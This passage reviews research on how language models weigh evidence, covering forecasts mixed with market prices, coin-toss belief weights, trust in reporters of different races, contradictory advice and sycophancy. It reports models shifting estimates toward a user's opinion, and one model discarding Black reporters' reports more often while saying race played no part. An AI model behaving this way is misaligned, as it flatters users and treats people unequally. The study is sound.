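Here A is the average of (f − g)² and M is the average of (f − g) × (g − y). A model is useful only if its differences from the outside forecast correlate with the outside forecast's errors, however large those differences are. In the example above, A is 0.09 and M is −0.03, so the model should get a weight of one third, which improves the score by 0.01.

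Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions with outside forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. The best of their four language models had a Brier score about 25 per cent worse than the outside forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, still improved on the outside forecasts by 3.35 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9). The models contributed more on questions where few people had traded or forecast. The models made their forecasts after the events. Their training data should have ended at least a month before each forecast date, but it may have included some information about the outcomes.

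*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar result for a more elaborate forecasting system. In heavily traded markets, the market price was more accurate than the system, but a combination of the two that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone.

A model that sees the price could in principle do this mixing itself. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.1 does. The questions were 856 contracts from Kalshi, a prediction-market company that employs one of the authors. Each contract paid out if a company used a particular word in its next earnings call. One week before the call, the model received the transcript of the previous call and recent news, with or without the market price.

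| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with transcript and news | 0.1991 |
| Model that also saw the price, without instructions on using it | 0.1674 |
| Model told to treat the price as a prior and update it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70 per cent price, 30 per cent updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Telling the model to treat the price as a prior removed three quarters of the gap between its forecasts and the market's. The rest is still a failure of updating, because the model could have matched the market by repeating the price, and its revisions made the forecasts worse on average. One likely reason is that traders had already read the same transcript and news, so the price already reflected that evidence and the model counted it twice by updating on it.

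The model's revisions were worst where the market was most confident. Its forecast and the market price fell on opposite sides of 50 per cent for 70 contracts. The model was closer to the outcome than the market was in 22 of the 38 cases where the market put the chance between 50 and 70 per cent, but in only 1 of the 14 where the market put it above 70 per cent.

The final mixture beat the market's score by only 0.0010, or less than 1 per cent, and it predicted about four more of the 856 contracts correctly. The paper's text once gives the market's score as 0.1441 instead of 0.1402, which would make the gain about five times as large.

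Tiwari and colleagues also found that when a model saw the outside forecast first, the improvement available from mixing that forecast with the model's answer fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Seeing the forecast thus removed about half of what these models could add. A model that combined it correctly with its own knowledge would lose nothing, since its answer would be at least as good as any mixture made afterwards. For now, someone with a good outside forecast will probably do better to leave it out of the prompt, ask the model for its own estimate, and combine the two with a fixed weight.

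## How firmly models hold a stated rate against new observations

GPT-5.1's revisions to market prices in Kim and colleagues' test were too large on average. How much a model should revise a starting number depends on how much evidence supports that number, which is hard to measure for a market price but easy to control with coin tosses.

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely at the outset. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is:

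(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Adding 1 to the number of heads and 2 to the number of tosses has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail. The formula gives 50 per cent both after one head in two tosses and after twenty heads in forty, but further tosses should move the first estimate much more than the second.

| Tosses so far | Chance of heads | After one more head | After 16 more tosses with 12 heads |
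|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 2/4 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% | 14/20 = 70% |
| 20 heads in 40 | 21/42 = 50% | 22/43 = 51% | 33/58 = 57% |

A model that answers 50 per cent in both cases is right both times, but its answer does not show how it will respond to the next toss. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a belief's current prediction from its weight, which is the number of new observations the prediction counts for. The two beliefs in the table should have weights of 2 and 40.

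### Measuring the weight of a belief

Li and colleagues tested nine models whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The smallest had 8 billion parameters and the largest 397 billion. One was a Llama model, two were Gemma models and six were Qwen models. Each prompt described a coin with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and then gave information about that chance in one of four forms:

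- a record that listed up to 64 tosses in order;
- the counts of heads and tails from such a record;
- a rate reported by a source, along with how often the source had been accurate in the past (95 or 55 per cent of the time);
- an instruction to assume a rate, which in its strongest version applied "regardless of any observations".

The prompt then usually listed sixteen new tosses, of which either four or twelve were heads. Li and colleagues compared the model's predictions across many such prompts by fitting this equation:

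final prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

Here π is the share of heads that the original information conveyed, κ is the share of heads in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The slope *a* measures how much the old information still affects the prediction, and *S* measures how much the new tosses affect it. With *m* new tosses, the weight is:

w = m × a ÷ S

For example, suppose an ideal observer sees 64 tosses and then 16 more. If the first 64 were 75 per cent heads instead of 25, the final prediction would be 39 points higher. The same change in the 16 new tosses would raise it by 9.8 points. The old tosses have four times the effect of the new ones, so they count as 4 × 16 = 64 observations. Because the measure is a ratio, it still gives the right weight for a model that pulls all its answers towards 50 per cent, as long as this shrinks the effects of old and new evidence by the same proportion.

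An ideal observer gives 64 tosses a weight of 64 whether it reads them as a list or as counts, since their order is irrelevant. It gives a strict instruction infinite weight, because the instruction is part of the problem's definition and no observation can overturn it. The right weight for a source's report is less obvious.

### Rates reported by a source

Li and colleagues asked the models for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and, in a second question, for the probability of heads on the next toss. The correct answers match when the probability is written as a percentage, but the models gave the same reported rate very different weights under the two questions. The table gives these weights, measured in observations, for the six smaller models.

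| Model (billions of parameters) | Source's rate, next 100 tosses | Source's rate, next toss | Instruction, next 100 tosses | Instruction, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8) | Not revised | 54 | Not revised | 49 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 288 | 10 | Not revised | 48 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 205 | 23 | Not revised | Not revised |
| Qwen3 (32) | 77 | 5.5 | Not revised | Not revised |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 95 | 6.0 | Not revised | 433 |
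| Qwen3.8 (27) | 11 | 4.2 | Not revised | 163 |

The largest weights are imprecise. For example, the 95 per cent interval for Qwen3-8B's weight of 288 runs from 160 to 714. In most of the models, the fall between the two questions is still far too big to be due to chance.

Llama-3.1-8B does not revise the source's rate partly because it fails to use tosses at all when asked about the next 100. Li and colleagues compared its answers after 75 per cent heads and after 25 per cent heads in the new tosses. When the original information was a record of 64 tosses, the answers differed by only 2 points, compared with about 10 for an ideal observer. The model may therefore not have given the source any extra weight.

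Judging whether these weights are too high requires an assumption about how the source can be wrong. Li and colleagues describe an observer who thinks the source is exactly right with some probability and otherwise uninformative. Suppose a source that is right 95 per cent of the time reports a 25 per cent chance of heads. The observer's initial estimate is 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 50, or about 26 per cent. If four of the next sixteen tosses are heads, the estimate moves to 25 per cent. If twelve are heads, the observer disregards the report and answers 72 per cent. The source is then almost certainly wrong, because twelve heads are about 1,700 times more probable when every chance of heads is equally likely than when the chance is 25 per cent.

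The weight formula, fitted to this observer's predictions, gives the report a weight of about 1.6 observations, or 0.9 if the source is right 55 per cent of the time. By that standard, all six models gave the reported rate too much weight under both questions.

A higher weight could be reasonable. The source might have watched hundreds of tosses, and its rate should then count as much as hundreds of observations. Half of the prompts mentioned that the source had based its estimate on observations, but not how many. Either 10 or 288 could be a reasonable guess at that number, but using both for the same source is inconsistent.

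The models also used the source's past accuracy unevenly. An unreliable source should have less influence at the start, and any source should lose influence once the tosses contradict it. When asked about the next 100 tosses, only Qwen3-32B showed both patterns. Its first answers moved by 99 per cent of any difference in the rates reported by the reliable source, and by 82 per cent for the unreliable one. After sixteen new tosses, it kept 83 per cent of the first effect and 45 per cent of the second. The observer described above would have kept less than a tenth of either.

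### Stated estimates and continuations

Li and colleagues also measured the probability that a model would continue "Next outcome:" with heads. Which measure the information affected depended on the form in which it was given. The table gives the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means the answer fully follows the conveyed rate and 0 means the rate has no effect on the answer.

| Information given | Stated estimate for the next 100 tosses | Continuation probability |
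|---|---|---|
| Rate from a source | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Record of 64 tosses | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Telling this model that a coin lands heads 25 per cent of the time would have almost no effect on the outcomes it then wrote, even though its answer when asked for an estimate would suggest that it had accepted the figure.

The split is less extreme in other models. Qwen3-8B's continuation probability followed the source's rate with a slope of 0.38, and in the larger Qwen3.8-27B both measures responded to both kinds of information. Part of the split also comes from what the model is asked to estimate. When Li and colleagues asked for the probability of heads on the next toss instead of the number of heads in the next 100, Llama's estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.43.

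An earlier study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), found that stated rates had little influence on how small open models completed a sentence. Each prompt stated a rate, such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", and then began a sentence about a coin toss. Models trained only to predict text gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, whatever the stated rate. Versions trained to follow instructions matched the stated rate better, especially when it was 0 or 100 per cent, but still leaned towards heads. In a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference.

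Listing actual tosses in the prompt worked better than stating the rate. As few as three tosses brought the predictions noticeably closer to the intended rate, though even a hundred left some error. Gupta and colleagues conclude that observed tosses outweigh a stated rate, but their evidence comes mainly from comparing prompts that state a rate with prompts that list tosses, not from prompts in which the two conflict.

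Li and colleagues tested a stated rate against observations by giving models a source's rate, then four example tosses that pointed to a different one. Qwen3-8B's continuation followed the stated rate with a slope of 0.60 and the examples with a slope of 0.33. Llama's followed the examples with a slope of only 0.11. Observed tosses therefore don't always outweigh a stated rate, at least when there are only four of them.

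Gupta and colleagues also measured how quickly models forget old tosses. They listed 100 tosses and changed the coin's chance of heads from 75 to 25 per cent halfway through. The models' predictions roughly matched Bayesian updating if each new toss first reduced the count of all earlier ones by a fixed factor γ. Under such a rule, the weight of the accumulated evidence can never exceed:

1 ÷ (1 − γ)

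The best-fitting factors, from about 0.31 to 0.91, imply a maximum weight of 1.4 to 11 tosses. Forgetting is sensible when a coin's behaviour changes, as it did here, so these low weights are not necessarily mistakes. In Li and colleagues' test, the prompt said that the chance of heads was fixed, but Llama's continuation gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of only 17.

### Stated odds that the following text ignores

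Mondal and colleagues found the same gap between answers and continuations in ten open models with up to 235 billion parameters. One prompt described a random choice between options A and B and said they were equally likely. The models then gave A a probability of 72 to 99 per cent as the next word. With six equally likely options, they gave A 24 to 79 per cent instead of 17. In multiple-choice questions about the same kind of choice, models identified the options as equally likely.

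Some of this is a tendency to name the first option. Swapping the order of "left" and "right" reversed Llama-3.3-70B's slight preference, but Mistral-Small-24B favoured "left" in either position. Neither preference is related to the stated odds.

After reading that a fair die had landed on a particular number, the models also became either more likely or less likely to predict that number for the next roll, even though the rolls were independent. With fair coins, they chose the most likely result less often after reading about an earlier set of tosses, though most models still answered the multiple-choice version correctly.

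A continuation error can distort the reasoning that follows it. In the hospital example, Mondal and colleagues wrote the opening of the reply, up to the word before the diagnosis, so Llama-3.3-70B could not calculate first. The model gave anxiety a probability of 99.08 per cent as the diagnosis. It then correctly calculated that burnout was more likely than anxiety, but still concluded that anxiety was the most likely diagnosis.

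### The same tosses as a list and as counts

The counts of heads and tails contain all the relevant information in a list of tosses, but the models treated the two differently. The table shows how much weight five of the nine models gave to 64 tosses, and every figure would be 64 if the models updated correctly.

| Model (billions of parameters) | List, next 100 tosses | Counts, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Counts, next toss |
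|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8) | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 (235) | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 (397) | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across both questions, the nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when shown a list and 9 to 151 when shown counts. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When asked about the next toss, the three largest gave lists and counts nearly equal weight, but at most half the weight they should have.

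Qwen3-235B's weight of 100 is an average across answers that ignored the new tosses and answers that used them. The model read counts and then new tosses, and was asked about the next 100 tosses. It repeated the original proportion unchanged in 74 per cent of its answers and used the new tosses in some of the rest. Few individual answers may therefore have reflected a weight near 100.

The number of tosses behind the counts had little effect on the smaller models' answers. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B gave counts from 8 tosses a weight of 71 and counts from 64 tosses a weight of 52. It used the proportion of heads but made little use of the total.

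Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison that avoids the weight formula. They took cases in which a list and a set of counts had led the same model to estimates for the next toss within 2 points of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the count-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the list-based one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the list-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far. The two moved equally only in Qwen3-32B.

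The layout of the new tosses also mattered. When they appeared on a separate line after a list of 64, Llama's continuation followed them with a slope of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for an ideal observer. When the same tosses continued the original line, the slope was zero. New tosses given as counts moved models' estimates about twice as far as the same tosses written out.

These errors have no consistent direction, so users can't correct them with a fixed adjustment. Li and colleagues tested this by making seven predictions, based on the three smallest models, before they ran the next three. Predictions that the question and the form of the evidence would change the weight held in five of six cases. Predictions about how the weight would change held in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate.

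### Why the amount of evidence gets lost

Li and colleagues propose that the models look back over the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running total of the evidence behind an estimate. How they weigh the stated rate against new observations would then depend on which parts of the text they use. This would explain why the wording of a question can change the weighting, since different questions may direct a model to different parts of the text.

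Researchers tested whether Llama-3.1-8B stores a total as it reads a list of tosses. They let the model process 64 tosses normally, then hid the first 48 from everything that came after. If the model had stored a total, hiding them should have made little difference. Instead, the list's influence on the next prediction fell to 34 per cent of its former size, and its weight fell to 29 per cent.

Li and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly, much as Kumaran and colleagues did in their work on abstention, by adding the pattern that distinguishes lists with many heads from lists with few. This changed the predictions of both 8-billion-parameter models, as a real list would, but sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect. At most 12 per cent of it remained in Llama and at most 24 per cent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42 and 43 per cent of the effect of real lists. A neutral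 passage about a library, used in place of the new tosses, left the effect intact.

Qwen3.8-27B did not fit the pattern. After sixteen tosses, it kept 34 to 61 per cent of the artificial change, compared with 29 per cent of the change produced by a real list. Most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at earlier text, which could explain the difference. But the model also belongs to a newer generation, and the test included only one such model, so the cause is uncertain.

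### Writing out the counts first

Most of the errors in weight disappeared when models reasoned in writing before answering. Li and colleagues tested this by asking three Qwen models about the next toss. The table gives the weight of 64 tosses for two of these models.

| Model (billions of parameters) | List, direct answer | List, after reasoning | Counts, direct answer | Counts, after reasoning |
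|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 28 | 63 | 107 | 67 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 30 | 58 | 23 | 65 |

The third model, Qwen3.5-122B, gave the list a weight of 17 and the counts a weight of 16 when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, both weights were between 58 and 67.

In their reasoning, the models nearly always wrote down the numbers of heads and tails in the old evidence, added those from the new tosses and calculated a proportion from the total. A model that adds 4 heads in 16 tosses to 27 heads in 64 therefore gives the old evidence four times the weight of the new.

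The answer then depended on the count the model had written, even when that count was wrong. Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads in a list that contained 27 and answered 41 per cent instead of 42. When a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B should have changed its answer, the answer matched the written count in 179 of 183 cases. After a list of 64 tosses, 64 to 79 per cent of answers matched the true total, compared with 94 to 99 per cent when the prompt supplied the counts. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise predictions over many turns, includes running totals in some of its coin prompts, which removes this source of error.

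Counting a long list also made responses longer. The typical response to a list of 64 tosses and a new set was about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens (words and word fragments) long, more than twice as long as when the prompt gave the counts.

Reasoning did less to settle the weight of a source's rate, because the prompt gave no count to add. The three models gave it between 3 and 9 observations, and their reasoning used several incompatible rules. For a source that is right 95 per cent of the time and reports a 25 per cent chance of heads, followed by 12 heads in 16 tosses, the main ones work out as follows:

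| Rule | Answer | Share of responses, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the source and use the tosses | 72–75% | 26–54% |
| Mix the source's rate and the tosses, with 95% of the weight on the source | 27% | 10–47% |
| Use the tosses to work out whether the source is right | 72% | 6–46% |

The first rule gives nearly the right answer here, but it discards useful information when the tosses are few or agree with the source. The second rule is wrong because it uses the source's past accuracy but leaves out the evidence from the new tosses about this particular report. A written calculation therefore corrected the models' handling of counts much more reliably than their handling of testimony. With counts, they chose the right method almost every time.

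### Three proprietary models from 2026

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 4 Argon from Google and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. They turned reasoning off for the first two. Reasoning cannot be turned off in Claude Opus 5.5, so they used its lowest setting, and the model wrote hidden reasoning for 98 per cent of the prompts.

| Model | 64 tosses as a list | 64 tosses as counts | Rate from a source |
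|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 67–72 | 39–49 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58–59 | 59–64 | 1.9–2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 1.2 |

The ranges cover the two questions. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the ideal weight for both lists and counts. GPT-6 Sol came close for lists but gave the counts too little weight, which is odd because counts are easier to use. None of the three models revised an instruction.

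The models' low weights for a source's rate are close to the weight of about one observation that the formula gives for an observer who drops a source once the tosses contradict it. The low weights therefore don't necessarily mean that the models failed to trust the prompt. The weight alone isn't enough to tell whether they followed that rule, since a model that ignored the source whenever it had sixteen tosses would also have a weight near zero.

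The comparison with the open models is not exact. Li and colleagues could test the proprietary models only through complete replies, and switching to complete replies changed the weights measured for the two open models they tested both ways. They also could not see how the proprietary models computed their answers, so the better results may come from hidden reasoning, training or something else. The results do show that not all models make the errors found in the nine open models.

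### From coins to debates

Coin tosses have a known likelihood ratio, so researchers can calculate exactly how far any sequence should move an estimate, which they can't do for a rebuttal in a debate. Coin tosses are therefore better than debates for testing whether a model gives a stated rate the right weight, but they are a poor test of whether it can judge the strength of evidence.

The weights suggest how easily a stated 50 per cent could become 57. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B gave a source's rate for the next toss roughly the weight of six observations. At that weight, one favourable observation raises 50 per cent to (3 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1), or 57.1 per cent. Qwen3-8B gave an instruction the weight of 48 observations, so the same rise would take eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones. Prasad and Nguyen's sentence defined the debaters' chance as exactly 50 per cent, so it resembles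 an instruction more than a source's report.

Giving the stated rate very little weight would not by itself make confidence drift, because an unfavourable observation would lower the estimate as much as a favourable one raised it. For the average to rise to 57, debaters must also have treated too much of what they read as favourable.

Coin experiments leave out the most likely reasons for that. In them, the model has no side to defend, nothing to gain from heads and no arguments to assess. It also reads tosses that someone else supplied, whereas a model in a debate has written more than half of the speeches it has seen by its final rating.

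One of Li and colleagues' control experiments comes closer to the debater's position. They asked models to write sixteen simulated tosses of the coin before predicting the next outcome. Simulated tosses carry no information about a real coin, so they should not affect the prediction. But when the prompt gave a source's rate, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation followed the share of heads in its own simulated tosses with a slope of 0.79, and Qwen3.8-27B's with a slope of 1.05. At Llama's slope, inventing twelve heads instead of eight would raise the predicted chance of heads by about 20 points. The experiment shows that some models let text they made up override a rate they were given. It does not establish that debaters treated their own speeches as evidence, because Gemma-3-12B moved in the opposite direction and the test measured continuations rather than stated estimates.

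## Updating on reports, advice and disagreement

When a model learns a fact from someone's report, such as the result of a coin toss, it has to judge how likely the reporter is to be right as well as what the fact would imply if true. Li and colleagues' coin prompts stated the source's accuracy, but most prompts do not. Users pass on what a colleague said, or disagree, and the model has to decide how much to change its existing estimate.

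### What a report is worth

Suppose one urn holds 80 per cent red chips and another holds 80 per cent blue chips. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a chip, and a reporter who is right 80 per cent of the time announces that it is red. There are two ways to get a red report: the chip is red and the reporter is right, or the chip is blue and the reporter is wrong. The probability of a red report is therefore:

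from the red urn: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

from the blue urn: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The likelihood ratio is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, and the chance that the urn is the red one rises from 50 to 68 per cent. A model that saw the red chip itself should go to 80. If *q* is the reporter's reliability, the estimate after a red report is 0.2 + 0.6*q*:

| Reliability of the reporter | Chance of the red urn after a red report |
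|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 20% |

A reporter who is right half the time provides no information. One who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the listener can reverse every report.

### How models judged the reporter

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, gave this problem to six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran four of the models at two levels of reasoning effort, which made ten configurations. Each model was told the make-up of the urns and the prior, saw one chip itself and read another participant's report of a second chip. It updated on its own chip, stated how reliable it thought the reporter was, and then combined the two pieces of evidence. The reports were true 80 per cent of the time, but the prompt did not give that figure.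 The prompt called the reporter "another participant" or used one of 21 descriptions, such as left-handed, French or a Black male professor. The English part of the study had 6,600 sessions, 30 for each way of describing the reporter in each configuration.

In nine of the ten configurations, the models combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5. In a fifth of its sessions, it missed the correct update by more than 0.25 in log odds (about 4 percentage points for an estimate near 80 per cent). The prompt told the models to use Bayes' rule and divided the work into stages, so the result shows what they can do with guidance.

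The errors came from the reporter's reliability, the one number the models had to supply themselves. In many sessions they put it at exactly 50 per cent, which discards the report. Hardly any answers fell between 50 and 60 per cent, so the models seem to have made a separate decision to discard a report, rather than doing so out of extreme distrust. The table compares reporters described as Black with those described as white, and each figure in the first two columns is based on 150 sessions.

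| Model (reasoning effort) | Black reporter discarded | White reporter discarded | Trust in Black reporter otherwise | Trust in white reporter otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low) | 34% | 13% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high) | 46% | 9% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (low) | 35% | 47% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (high) | 30% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 93% | 93% |
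| Claude Sonnet 5 (low) | 15% | 13% | 79% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | 39% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 0% | 0% | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 0% | 0% | 91% | 86% |

For the tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked 54 per cent of sessions before the model produced an answer. The filter blocked sessions more often for Black reporters (66 per cent) than for white ones (41 per cent).

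The gap of 46 to 9 per cent comes from one model at one setting. Terra at low effort discarded white reporters more often, and Opus discarded nobody. These models therefore commonly discard reports, but rarely with a large racial gap. When Luna did assess a report, it gave Black reporters slightly more trust than white ones, so a study that dropped the discarded reports would miss the gap and find a small bias in the opposite direction. Over all of Luna's high-effort sessions, average trust was 69 per cent for Black reporters and 78 per cent for white ones. In the worked example, those averages would move an even estimate to 61 and 67 per cent respectively, when the correct figure is 68.

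Terra's averages are misleading in another way. It either discarded a report or trusted it completely, so its average trust was about 80 per cent, which matched the true reliability. But almost every individual judgement was wrong. In the worked example, a model that behaved this way would answer either 50 or 80 per cent, when the correct answer is 68.

A reliability of 50 per cent is a poor assumption about a stranger, because it implies that people are as likely to name the wrong colour as the right one. A model with no information about a reporter could arrive at it by treating every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent and makes the report uninformative. In many of their written justifications, the models reasoned similarly, noting that the reporter had no track record. The reporter's own words may have encouraged this, because each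 report ended with a doubt about how much it showed. However, this reasoning cannot justify treating two strangers differently when only their race differs.

Arnold and colleagues attribute the gap to training that discourages models from using race in a judgement. A model can follow such a rule by trusting the reporter as much as it would one with no description, or by refusing to assess the reporter. Luna often did the second while stating that race played no part. More reasoning widened the gap between otherwise matching Black and white reporters from 21 to 39 points. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not compare models before and after such training. It also fits the results for some descriptions badly. Luna discarded "Indigenous" reporters in 67 per cent of high-effort sessions, but mentioned identity in only 3 per cent of its justifications, compared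 with 65 per cent for "Black".

### Instructions and feedback

Two obvious instructions made matters worse. With a warning in the prompt that reports were not always accurate, Luna's trust in the reporters it assessed fell only from 83 to 77 per cent, a reasonable response. But the share of sessions in which it discarded Black reporters rose from 34 to 72 per cent, and the share in which it discarded white reporters rose from 13 to 37 per cent. With an instruction to treat the description as irrelevant, it discarded 63 to 93 per cent of reporters in each group, including those with no description.

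Feedback worked better. Arnold and colleagues ran sessions of twelve rounds with the same reporter and scored the model's stated trust after each round, using the squared penalty that Schwardmann and colleagues used to reward debaters. Trust of 50 per cent always scores 0.75, and trust of 80 per cent scores 0.84 on average if the reporter is right 80 per cent of the time. Scoring alone made Luna's answers worse at low effort. In nearly every session, it stated 50 per cent trust in all twelve rounds.

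When Luna also learned after each round whether the report had been true, its trust rose from 51 to 76 per cent over the twelve rounds. It followed the rule for coin tosses, which divides the number of true reports plus 1 by the total number of reports plus 2. A learner using this rule with such a reporter should state about 75 per cent in the last round and average 0.809 points per round, and Luna averaged 0.808. When Black and white reporters had identical records, Luna's trust in them rose together.

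In four of the five configurations tested with this feedback, the racial gap in trust fell below 2 points by the last rounds. This was partly because Luna, Terra and Sonnet distrusted everyone at first, discarding 80 to 100 per cent of first reports under these rules. Opus began with 90 per cent trust in Black reporters and 82 per cent in white ones, and its trust fell as the record grew. The remedy requires someone to reveal the truth many times, so it cannot be used for a single report from a stranger.

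### Advice that contradicts the model's own answer

In the urn game, the model has not already chosen a colour. More often, a model has already given an answer when somebody contradicts it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) use an experiment to separate the effect of the contradiction from the effect of having answered.

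A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The prompt also included advice from another language model, which agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out, and stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could test all 36 combinations on every question. The main model was Google's Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each combination.

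Bayes' rule gives the correct response to disagreement. If the model's confidence in its answer is *c* and the adviser's accuracy is *a*, then after the adviser picks the other option:

odds that the first answer is right = c/(1 − c) × (1 − a)/a

A model that is 80 per cent sure and meets a contradictory adviser with 70 per cent accuracy should drop to odds of 4 × 3/7, or 63 per cent, and keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if it was less confident than the adviser is accurate. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched far too readily:

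| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which switching is correct | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the clearest failure, because the prompt explained that 50 per cent was chance level. Advice at chance level has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should have no effect. Some switching was random, since the researchers sampled the answers and Gemma occasionally changed its answer without any advice, but this randomness cannot explain thresholds above 90 per cent.

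Showing Gemma its own first answer had the opposite effect. Opposing advice made Gemma switch 85 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39 per cent when it was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never switched, and its confidence rose well above the correct level although it had received no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. The next table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's confidence in its first answer and the Bayesian figure.

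| Model | Answer visible, no advice | Answer hidden, opposing advice | Answer visible, opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +14 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | +14 | −31 | −25 |

In ordinary conversation a model can see what it said earlier, so the last column matters most to users. The larger Gemma model's average confidence after a contradiction was about right, but only because the two errors almost cancelled. GPT-4o's average confidence was still 25 points too low. The same two biases can therefore make one model seem too resistant to contradiction and another too easily swayed.

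Kumaran and colleagues also report that, with the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, and agreeing advice 1.10 times as much. A few cases can dominate the average ratio for opposing advice, because its denominator, the correct change, is zero when the adviser is at chance level and close to zero when the model is nearly certain. The differences in points do not have this problem and support the same conclusion.

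The effect of a visible answer vanished when the prompt attributed that answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then switched 33 per cent of the time with the answer visible and 31 per cent with it hidden. This counts against one possible defence of the effect, which is that a model's judgement varies between attempts, so its earlier answer is a second noisy reading of the same question and deserves some weight. An answer from a similar model should deserve weight for the same reason. Gemma was also not merely copying the visible answer. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and planted a wrong answer as the model's own, it changed that answer in 74.5 per cent of cases.

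*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also reports this bias, finding in tests on 19 models that they may favour their own earlier choices when judging options. The bias plausibly affected the debates, since each model could see its own speeches, though the debaters showed no matching tendency to give way to their opponents' arguments.

In 2026 Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors published a later version of the advice study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with the same two conclusions. All these confidence figures are continuation probabilities, and confidence stated in words might behave differently. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) concludes that continuation probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to it. If so, a visible answer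 might inflate stated confidence even more, but the advice experiment did not ask models to state their confidence.

### When the opinion is the user's

The fictitious adviser was a stranger with a stated accuracy. A user who writes "I believe this will happen" doesn't say how often they are right, and developers have trained the model to please users.

Atwell and colleagues measure sycophancy by how much more a model shifts its estimate when an opinion comes from the user than when the same opinion comes from a stranger. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a culture would accept it. The table shows how far each opinion moved six models' direct estimates, in log odds. The last column shows how far the extra movement for the user would shift an estimate of 50 per cent.

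| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's | 50 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Every model shifted its answers further toward an opinion when the user held it than when a stranger did, but the size of the difference varied widely. GPT-4o-mini's answers shifted by 0.40 when the user's opinion was added, but four fifths of that shift also occurred when a stranger held the opinion, so the comparison with a stranger is needed to isolate the user's influence. The two small Llama models ignored the stranger's opinion or moved slightly away from it, but moved a long way toward the user's, which is hard to explain as a response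 to evidence.

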